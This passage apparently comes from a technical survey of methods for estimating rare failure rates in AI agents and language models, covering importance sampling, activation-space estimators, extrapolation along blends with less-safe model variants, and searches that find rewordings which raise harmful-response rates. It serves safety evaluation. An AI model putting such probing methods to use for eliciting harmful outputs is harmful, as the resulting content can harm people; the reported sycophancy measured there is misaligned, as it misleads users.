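In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car in the racing game TORCS and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. Each run, or episode, began with a random track shape for the car or a random standing pose for the humanoid. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, and the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000. To measure the true rates, the researchers ran 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, enough to bring two standard errors to at most 5% of the driving rate and 20% of the humanoid rate.

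The failure predictor estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition. The language-model equivalent is a critic whose only input is the prompt. The predictor was trained on episodes from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which the agent's training had already produced. Its inputs also included how far training had progressed and how much random noise training was adding to the agent's actions.

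The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. Suppose the finished agent falls from the same poses as an early version, in the same proportions, but a hundredth as often. The predictor can then learn which poses are dangerous from the early version's many falls. Its predictions may greatly understate or overstate how much safer the finished agent is, but they are all wrong by the same factor, which cancels when the tester turns the predictions into a sampling distribution. A plug-in estimate of the failure rate would be wrong by that factor.

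#### Why the square root

The best proposal, as noted earlier, draws each condition in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability. To see why, write $d(x)$ for the ordinary probability of condition $x$, $r(x)$ for its probability under the proposal, and $Q(x)$ for the probability that the agent fails from it. Each episode contributes $d(x)/r(x)$ to the estimate if the agent fails and zero otherwise. The average of the squared contribution is

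$$\sum_x r(x)\left(\frac{d(x)}{r(x)}\right)^2 Q(x) \;=\; \sum_x \frac{d(x)^2\,Q(x)}{r(x)} .$$

The average contribution is always the true failure rate $R$, so the proposal that minimizes this sum also minimizes the variance. If the tester draws in proportion to $d(x)\,Q(x)^a$ for some exponent $a$, the sum becomes

$$\Big(\sum_x d(x)\,Q(x)^{a}\Big)\Big(\sum_x d(x)\,Q(x)^{1-a}\Big).$$

An exponent of 0 is direct sampling and gives a product of $R$. If every condition carries some risk, an exponent of 1 also gives $R$, so sampling in proportion to the risk itself is no better than direct sampling. The product is smallest at $a = 1/2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other proposal gives a smaller one.

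A perfect predictor can help more when the risk is spread less evenly across conditions. If one condition in 1,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail, the best proposal draws only the risky one. It reaches a relative standard error of 10% after 100 episodes, while direct sampling needs about 200,000. If every condition has the same risk, the best proposal is direct sampling. So if a language model has the same query risk on every prompt, no choice of prompts can speed up the estimate, and the tester has to steer the responses as well.

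The tester draws a condition at random, keeps it with probability equal to the square root of the predictor's output, and otherwise draws again. This is fast because running the predictor takes much less computation than simulating an episode.

#### Results

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to find one failure and how many to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

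| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median agent) | Direct sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | With predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate | Direct sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | With predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate directly took more episodes than training the agent, which used fewer than 300,000. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed for an estimate by a factor of 34 for the humanoid and 14 for driving. The gains in finding a single failure were much larger, at factors of about 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for driving. A search can keep returning to the conditions with the highest predicted risk, but an estimate has to sample every kind of failure that contributes to the rate.

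Another test was to pick the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes, direct sampling had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Compared with direct sampling, sampling with the predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the safest, because the failure rate rose and fell during training.

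Uesato and colleagues warn that a small sample will often give too low a rate if the predictor underestimates the risk of some conditions. They mention several protections:

- A predictor trained on weaker agents usually errs on the high side.
- The humanoid predictor compares each pose with the most similar poses in its training data, and it gives higher probabilities when none of them is close.
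- An exponent below one half makes the proposal less dependent on the predictor.
- The tester can run direct sampling alongside and use its result if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the cost.

Direct sampling is the weakest of these protections for very rare failures, since it will usually find none. The paper also argues that its results show good coverage, because neglecting a kind of failure would have made the estimates vary widely. That argument relies on many repeated runs and a known failure rate. As the earlier two-token example showed, a single run can miss a kind of failure and still produce an estimate that looks precise.

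The first tests against known answers for language models involved much simpler events than harmful responses.

### Rare tokens from small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies transformers with one, two and four layers. These models always output the token with the highest score, or logit. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular target token.

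The researchers used eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words, and drew each token independently of the others. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind and recorded how often it output each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could make about 65,000 calls to the model, so direct sampling would estimate a rate of zero about half the time for the most common targets and almost always for the rarest.

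Two of their methods use importance sampling:

- **Independent-token sampling** calculates how much each possible token, at each position, tends to raise the target's logit. It then draws the helpful tokens more often, still choosing each position independently.
- **Random-walk sampling** starts from one input and repeatedly proposes replacing a single token. It accepts or rejects each change so that inputs with a high target logit come up more often. Unlike the first method, it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

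The other two use activation extrapolation, which never looks for an input that produces the target. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the target:

- **Recombination** (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) records the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which it computes its logits. It splits each record into a component along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder turns 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target.
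- **The normal fit** (Gaussian Logit Difference) measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, treats the gap as normally distributed, and extrapolates to the point where it closes.

Recombination works best when both parts contribute equally to the target event. Detecting an event with a rate of one in 100 million then takes roughly 10,000 records instead of 100 million. But recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently. Its accuracy improved with many more records, then levelled off below that of the importance samplers. The remaining error is a bias, like that of a critic's plug-in estimate.

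#### The scoring rule and the first ranking

Squared error would be a poor way to score these estimates, because the most common targets would dominate the average. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

An exact estimate scores zero, one ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Because several methods often returned zero, the researchers adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using a formula of the form $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$. They fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each method and kind of input, using the true rates of the other target tokens. The scores therefore show how much information the estimates contain after a calibration that requires known true rates, which a tester in the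 field would not have.

On average, both importance samplers beat recombination, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant. In the one-layer model, independent-token sampling had a lower average loss than random-walk sampling (1.37 against 1.55). Random-walk sampling was slightly better with two layers and clearly better with four (1.48 against 1.92). Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results also varied by input, and independent-token sampling did better for Spanish words in the four-layer model.

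The methods ranked in the same order on average when scored by the squared difference of logarithms instead. By that measure, the best method's calibrated estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the constant.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate based on activations could, in principle, provide a training signal before anyone has found a bad input.

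### How a new scoring rule changed the ranking

Parulekar and Liu returned to the same benchmark in 2026 with a new scoring rule and a new estimator. Their rule, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no calibration because it stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite at zero. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate $m$ times too low scores the same as one $m$ times too high, apart from a small effect of $\varepsilon$. Larger values of $\alpha$ penalize underestimates more, and $\alpha = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0$ is the Itakura–Saito loss. An optional weight increases the penalty for errors on the rarest events.

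The table shows how each rule scores a single error. The last row assumes a true rate of one in ten million and the $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used with $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito | Squared log error | Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
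| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | 334 |

The Itakura–Saito and Shifted-Power Bregman losses are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who is unsure of the rate gets the best expected score by reporting its average. Squared log error is not proper. If a rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, the average is about 5 in a million, but the report that minimizes expected squared log error is 1 in a million. A harm rate is an average over prompts, so averaging such reports would underestimate it. Even with a proper loss, which of two wrong estimates is better depends on $\alpha$.

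#### Splitting in activation space

Their new estimator applies splitting to the model's final activations instead of to text. It works as follows:

1. Record the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, rescale them so that every direction has a similar spread, and fit a heavy-tailed probability distribution to them.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.
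3. Keep the top 40% and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again. Move each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score below the current cutoff.
4. Repeat until the cutoff reaches zero, the point at which the model would output the target. Multiply the surviving fractions to get the estimate.

A rate of one in ten million takes about 18 rounds. The logit gap supplies the graded score that splitting needs.

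The next table compares average losses in the four-layer model under four rules. The first two columns give the calibrated scores from Wu and Hilton, and the last two give the uncalibrated scores from Parulekar and Liu. Only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Method | Itakura–Saito, calibrated | Squared log error, calibrated | Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 2$ |
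|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk sampling | 1.48 | 2.81 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Independent-token sampling | 1.92 | 4.04 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombination | 2.16 | 4.98 | 47 | 857 |
| Activation splitting | – | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Without calibration, the importance samplers went from best to worst. They often found no input that produced the target and returned zero, and at $\alpha = 2$ a single zero for an event with a rate of one in ten million costs about 300,000. Their averages therefore depend heavily on how often they returned zero and on the choice of $\varepsilon$. (The comparison between the two studies is not exact, because Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the recombination code that had made it look worse.)

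Of the two activation methods, splitting had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input type at $\alpha = 1.5$, but in none at $\alpha = 2$. Recombination did better at $\alpha = 2$ because it tends to overestimate, and the loss at that setting penalizes overestimates lightly. For five of the eight input types in the four-layer model, recombination's average loss at $\alpha = 2$ was between 4.1 and 5.2, the same as if its estimates had been uniformly 170 to 480 times too high.

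At $\alpha = 1.5$, even the winning methods had a higher average loss than a constant guess. Reporting a rate of one in ten million for every token, without running the model, would give an average loss of about 4.6, given how the true rates are spread over the benchmark's range. Splitting averaged 17, 51 and 28 on the three models, and the other methods did worse. The constant guess has an unfair advantage, because choosing it relies on knowing that all the true rates lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Still, a tester could not safely report the raw output of any of these methods as a failure rate.

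#### Consistent runs and noisy answers

Repeating a run would not have revealed the problem to a tester who didn't know the true rates. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated estimates for the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, while the errors differed between tokens by factors of four to more than a thousand. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the error.

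For splitting, much of the error seems to come from the distribution fitted in the first step. In a check on 12 hexadecimal targets, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, 8% with the paper's heavier-tailed distribution, and none with an even heavier-tailed one. The choice of distribution made little difference for Python code or English words. The moving step can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

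The brute-force estimates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with a rate of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting was no longer consistently better at $\alpha = 1.5$. It still did better for rates of about one to five in 100 million, where the brute-force estimates are more reliable. Recombination did better for rates above about 5 in 10 million in the two- and four-layer models.

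Splitting also takes a lot of computation. In the two-layer model, one estimate takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 7.6 million random inputs. That many direct samples would produce a token with a rate of one in 100,000 about 76 times, giving a relative standard error of 11%. The same samples could be used for every target token, whereas splitting has to start again for each one. Estimating the rates of 256 tokens by splitting takes nearly half the arithmetic of the brute-force run that measured the true rates.

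### Whole stories with no answer in the far tail

Dorman and colleagues moved from single tokens to passages of 100 tokens. They studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their main experiment used one prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros.

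The experiment used a method from physics called transition path sampling. It starts with a complete story, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. If the new version is harder to read, the method keeps it. If it is easier, the method keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the difference grows, and otherwise returns to the old version. Repeating this thousands of times produces a chain of stories that tend to become harder to read. Because the model itself writes each ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the rule for keeping a version. The tester therefore only needs to be able to have the model continue a partial text, which some commercial systems allow.

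Dorman and colleagues ran some chains with increasing pressure towards hard text and others with increasing pressure towards easy text. They combined all the samples with 200,000 ordinary stories and reweighted them to recover the model's own distribution. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million stories directly, using about the same number of tokens. The chains gave estimates for levels of difficulty orders of magnitude rarer than any in the direct sample, and their confidence intervals in that range were much narrower relative to the estimates.

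This is weaker evidence than the token experiments provide, because the true rates of such rare stories are unknown. Direct sampling can check the estimates only where it finds enough stories. Elsewhere, Dorman and colleagues checked whether separate chains agreed and whether longer chains changed the result. Doubling the length changed some estimates for the rarest stories by nearly their full value, so they consider those estimates reliable only to the right order of magnitude. The confidence intervals are calculated from differences between chains, so they don't account for any kind of text that every chain missed. With one of four additional prompts, direct sampling reached further than the chains at the easy end of the scale.

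The chains also got stuck. Some of the hardest text was a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula treats as one very long word. Once a chain had found such text, almost any new ending was easier to read, so the method kept rejecting changes. The model gave these passages a high probability compared with other difficult text. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model repeats itself when the text is far from anything in its training data.

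At the time, they knew of no method besides direct sampling for answering the same question. Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced a weighted ensemble, which doesn't require waiting for a chain to converge.

Transition path sampling suits readability because readability changes gradually, so a chain can move towards difficult text in small steps. For yes-or-no harm labels, Dorman and colleagues propose steering with a smoother substitute, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. This would help find harmful responses that use such words, but not those written in ordinary vocabulary.

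## Experiments on safety-trained chat models

The small models in the previous section ran fast enough for researchers to measure their rare outputs over billions of inputs. A chat model takes far more computation per response, and a judge has to label each response. The reference answer that estimates are checked against therefore comes from a sample, usually of 10,000 to 200,000 responses, and the sample size limits how small a rate a study can check. If the query risk is one in 1,000, a reference sample of 10,000 responses contains about ten harmful responses and gives a relative standard error of about 32%. At one in 10,000, it contains one harmful response on average and none 37% of the time. At one in 100,000, it contains none about 90% of the time.

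Ordinary benchmarks take far fewer samples, typically one to three responses per prompt, according to Broadwater (2026) in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. Broadwater took 100 responses per prompt and found that 5.5% of one model's responses failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. But even 100 harmless responses to a prompt show only that its query risk is below 3%. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives one failure rate as 0.0%. Because that figure is rounded, the true rate could be one in 3,000 or one in a billion.

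### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues gave five small open chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one response by always taking the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1. A small language model trained for the purpose gave each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

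| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable response | Requests with at least one harm in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models by harmfulness can depend on the number of responses sampled per request. With few responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 responses per request it responded harmfully to more.

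The last column is very sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 at random, 63% of requests that drew only harmless responses would still show at least one harm. The judge found harm for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its rate of random false alarms on that model's responses cannot exceed about one in 50,000. Random errors at that rate would explain little of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's style of refusal. Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

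### How the proposal works

Angell and colleagues estimate the same query risks with fewer responses by importance sampling. Their proposal starts from a less safe variant of the tested model. Making the variant less safe produces more harmful responses, but also makes them less like the tested model's own. Yang and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. If a share $r$ of the proposal's responses are harmful, the relative variance of an estimate from $n$ responses is

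$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful responses departs from the tested model's mix. It is zero when the two mixes have the same proportions. Suppose a strong variant responds harmfully half the time, with $\chi^2 = 20$. A relative standard error of 10% then takes 4,100 responses. A milder variant that responds harmfully only a tenth of the time, with $\chi^2 = 1$, needs 1,900.

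Angell and colleagues keep the proposal close to the tested model by mixing and switching back, as described earlier. The mixture's probability for each token is

$$q_{\text{mix}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \;=\; (1-\alpha)\,q(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) + \alpha\,\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}).$$

Suppose the tested model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.0004, the less safe variant does so with probability 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The mixture then opens with "Sure" about 30% of the time, which is 750 times as often as the tested model.

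The mixture generates only the opening tokens, and the tested model generates the rest. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the variant, the share $\alpha$ and the switching point from a grid of combinations. They generated each trial response with a randomly chosen combination, then selected the combination that gave the harmful responses the highest average log-probability after importance weighting. Other combinations can be scored by running the model over the existing responses again, without generating new ones. They searched on a tenth of the requests and used the selected combination as the proposal for all 313. In a test with 500 responses per request, this proposal had a lower error than proposals of various other strengths for every model.

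### What the reference can confirm

Most importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 responses per request agreed with the reference estimates from 10,000 directly sampled responses. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling, and that 500 responses are enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000.

The evidence for that last figure is weaker than it looks. At a risk of one in 10,000, the reference has a relative standard error of 100%, so matching it is an easy test. For a single harm in 10,000 responses, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the risk runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference sample contained no harm, which biases the remaining reference risks upward. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harm in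 the reference sample and entering the comparison, usually with a reference risk ten times too high.

Estimates of rates well below one in 10,000 therefore remain unchecked. For one question put to Phi-4, the estimated risk was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by direct sampling with any practical number of samples.

High estimates are easy to check by sampling responses directly, and Angell and colleagues did this for innocent rewordings of 100 requests. For each request, they took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 responses to it. For Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these rewordings produced at least one harmful response, compared with 11% of the original requests. The increase was similar for Qwen2.5-7B (from 17% to 64%) and smaller for Phi-4 (from 5% to 31%).

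They also tested the method on two other faults, flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. These experiments all used a proposal model and a judge, but no learned critic.

### A trained proposal for much rarer events

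Yang and colleagues point out that this approach is circular, because building and tuning the proposal requires examples of the target behaviour, which are hard to find when the behaviour is rare. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, does not need such examples because it trains the proposal on the smooth substitute score mentioned earlier.

They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate reliably by other means, including some as low as one in a billion. For events that depend on whether particular tokens appear, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation spent on training. With GPT-2 Small and 128 responses per estimate, the error for events rarer than one in ten million stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated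 runs, on average. In the same comparison, the chains of stories that Dorman and colleagues use produced no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

To get these firm reference values, the experiments use small models and simple events. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters, and the larger model, Gemma-2, has about 2.6 billion. Yang and colleagues also need a substitute score that is high for every important form of the event, since the sample may miss any form that scores low. This requirement is hard to meet for harm in ordinary language, because no one can list its forms in advance.

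### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, avoids importance weights altogether. It generates responses from blends of the tested model and a less safe variant. A setting $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the variant to 1 for the tested model. The tester measures the harm rate $P(\alpha)$ at several settings where harm is common, then assumes that its logarithm falls in a straight line:

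$$\log P(\alpha) \;\approx\; a + b\,\alpha .$$

Suppose 30% of responses are harmful at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha = 0.65$. The rate falls by a factor of ten for every 0.15 increase in $\alpha$, so extrapolating this trend gives about 1.4 in 10,000 at $\alpha = 1$. If the slope beyond $\alpha = 0.65$ is actually 10% steeper, the true rate is about 1.7 times lower.

The linear relationship between the setting and the log-rate has been observed but not derived from theory. It appears only where the rate is below about 50%, since a rate cannot exceed 100%. Changing the setting shifts the log-odds between any two next tokens linearly, but Reichherzer and colleagues point out that this does not make the log-rate of whole responses linear.

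The experiment tested Qwen 3 4B on 200 harmful requests. It kept the requests that produced no harmful response in 100 attempts, then split them into two groups according to whether 100,000 attempts produced at least one. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses.

That figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one from the safer group. It measures ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated rates, so multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. The split between the groups is also imprecise, because a request with a risk of one in 100,000 has a 63% chance of being put in the riskier group.

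Extrapolation also beat a plain version of importance sampling in this experiment. That version drew responses straight from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching back or search for better settings used in Angell and colleagues' study, so the result does not show that extrapolation would beat a tuned version.

A more basic objection is that the less safe variant may fail differently from the tested model. Suppose the tested model gives dangerous medical advice nine times in a million and insults the user once in a million, while the less safe variant only insults. Every blend where harm is common then shows only insults. The line can be straight and still end at one in a million, a tenth of the true harm rate. Importance sampling from the same variant would also miss the medical advice.

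### Extrapolation and reweighting on the same failures

Reichherzer and colleagues tested both approaches where this problem can arise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and examined how often it still wrote insecure code. In one task, the model has to compare two secret tokens in constant time, and it fails if it writes a plain equality check, whose running time can leak information. A program decides whether the code fails, which avoids errors from a language-model judge. The direct references each contain at least five failures and cover rates as low as a few in 100,000.

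Their method, ALE, moves the model along a similar path, but estimates the slope from a single batch of labelled responses. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses. Differentiating that sum and dividing by the rate gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\middle|\;y \text{ fails}\right],$$

where $p_\alpha$ is the model at setting $\alpha$, with higher settings now making failure more common. The slope is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures change, and the token probabilities supply it without further sampling.

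An invented example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. At the chosen setting, failure A has probability 0.08 and failure B has probability 0.02. Their log-probabilities rise by 1 and 3 per unit of $\alpha$, so the slope of the line is $0.8\times1 + 0.2\times3 = 1.4$. The tested model is five units lower, where the line predicts a failure rate of $0.1\,e^{-7}$, or 0.00009. But if the two rates of change stay constant, B's probability falls almost to zero while A's falls only to $0.08\,e^{-5}$, or 0.00054. The line's prediction is then about six times too low. Reweighting the sampled failures would give the right answer, since the batch contains both kinds.

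ALE sets its setting based on how far the model's output distribution has moved, which can be measured from responses without labels. It then labels 1,024 responses. For 37 of 41 targets, its estimate was within a factor of three of the direct reference. Fitting a line through four settings, as logit path extrapolation does, was less accurate with the same number of labels.

The comparison method was importance sampling with a cross-entropy search like that of Angell and colleagues, but limited to models on the same path. It was more accurate than ALE on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. It needed about 56,000 labelled responses in total, most of them for the search, while ALE needed 14,000. ALE also generated about 36,000 unlabelled responses, so it reduces labelling much more than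 generation.

For longer code, which can fail in several ways, the results depended on coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage as the share of failures in the direct reference whose program also appeared among the failures in ALE's labelled batch. The table shows seven of the 12 targets and gives each estimate as a multiple of the reference rate, so 1 is an exact match.

| Coverage | Reference rate | ALE extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting from the searched proposal |
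|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 0.00010 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 0.0011 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 97% | 0.00019 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.0072 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Reweighting worked better than extrapolation when coverage was full or nearly full. At zero coverage, its estimates were up to 77 times too low, or 11 times too high when the sample included one rare failure with a very large weight. Extrapolation came close to the reference rate for both targets with zero coverage. This is surprising because the sample contained none of the programs that account for that rate. The method does not guarantee such accuracy, and at 12% coverage its estimate was eight times too low.

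A tester in the field would not have the figures in the coverage column, because measuring coverage takes the large direct sample that these methods are meant to replace. A wide gap between the extrapolation and reweighting estimates is a useful warning, but two estimates from the same batch can miss the same failures. Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that Angell and colleagues' mixing and switching might also cover failures that this path misses. Neither ALE nor logit path extrapolation uses a learned critic.

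### Lower bounds that a bad guide cannot break

Nazeri and colleagues tested the proven lower bound described earlier, which adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses that a search finds. At each step of the search, a guide uses the model's internal activations and the probability of the text so far to pick the most promising partial response. The search then extends this response separately with each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens and passes each new text to the judge.

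The guide determines only which branches are searched. With a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches and gives a smaller total, but that total is still a valid lower bound, and more searching can only raise it.

The table shows four of their results at temperature 1, with ten candidate tokens per step. Each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen to a hundred direct responses, depending on their length.

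| Model and topic of the request | Direct rate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 in 10 million |
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2 in 100 trillion |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bank robbery | 8.6% | 2.4% to 21% | 4 in a billion |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16% | 5 in 10 quadrillion |

The first two rows show the method's advantage, since direct sampling found nothing and had a lower limit of zero. The last two show how loose the method's bound can be. For the bank robbery request, the bound was about 20 million times smaller than the observed rate, and a handful of direct responses gave a far better lower limit. A lower bound also cannot show that a model is safe enough to release, because that requires an upper limit.

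The proof depends on the judge because it assumes that text judged harmful stays harmful, whatever the model writes next. A list of forbidden words meets this assumption, because a word stays in the text once the model has written it. Six of the seven experiments used such lists. But a word list is a crude definition of harm. For example, one list included a common Python package for network work, so a response that merely named the package counted as harmful.

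A judge that classifies text by its meaning may break the assumption, because it might flag the first line of a recipe but clear the whole response when the text turns out to be a warning about a hoax. The search would already have counted all continuations of that first line as harmful, so its total could exceed the true risk. The guide is a fixed formula, but a trained critic could replace it without weakening the proof.

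### Rare errors in mathematics

The same statistical problem arises when a model almost always gets the right answer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with blanks for names and numbers that give about 100,000 versions. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the rare event was a wrong answer after a majority vote over several responses.

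Errors clustered around particular values. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from versions with the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini's errors came from versions with the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find these values, draw them more often and reweight the results. Their proposal is a distribution over problems. The tested model still writes every answer, and they use no critic.

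The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the template with the number 35, but most were far smaller. When a tenth of the final proposal was the original distribution, 40 of the 52 results were below five-fold, and a few showed no saving. These figures also somewhat favour the method, because they depend on two choices that a tester could not make without a reference value for the true rate. For each level of precision, they use the search sample size that turned out to be most efficient, and they leave out results whose confidence intervals contained the true rate too rarely.

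Majority voting increased the savings. On one template, the saving for Qwen rose from 3.7-fold with four votes to 16-fold with 16 votes. Kim and colleagues explain that voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. Voting also brings their sampling rule closer to the best one. They try to sample each problem in proportion to its probability of failure, but Uesato and colleagues proved that it is better to use the square root of that probability, unless every problem either always fails or never does. Voting pushes each problem's failure probability towards 0 or 1, where the two rules agree.

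Models that all scored above 99.9% on one template had clearly different error rates: 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. "Five nines" means an error rate of 0.001%, well below these. Kim and colleagues placed error rates below that level only where a million trials contained no error, which gave an upper limit of 0.00053%.

The researchers stored between 16 and 40 responses to each problem and drew votes from that store for both the estimate and the reference, instead of generating new responses for each trial. Agreement between the two shows that the sampling method works on the stored responses, but neither accounts for rare errors that are missing from the store.

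### A critic trained on five responses per prompt

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) trained a critic to find risky prompts that a short test has missed. The critic's only input is the prompt. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and collected five responses to each. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict failure from the prompt's wording and meaning. They scored each prompt using trees trained without any prompt of the same intent, and checked the predictions against a separate run of 150 responses per prompt.

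| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
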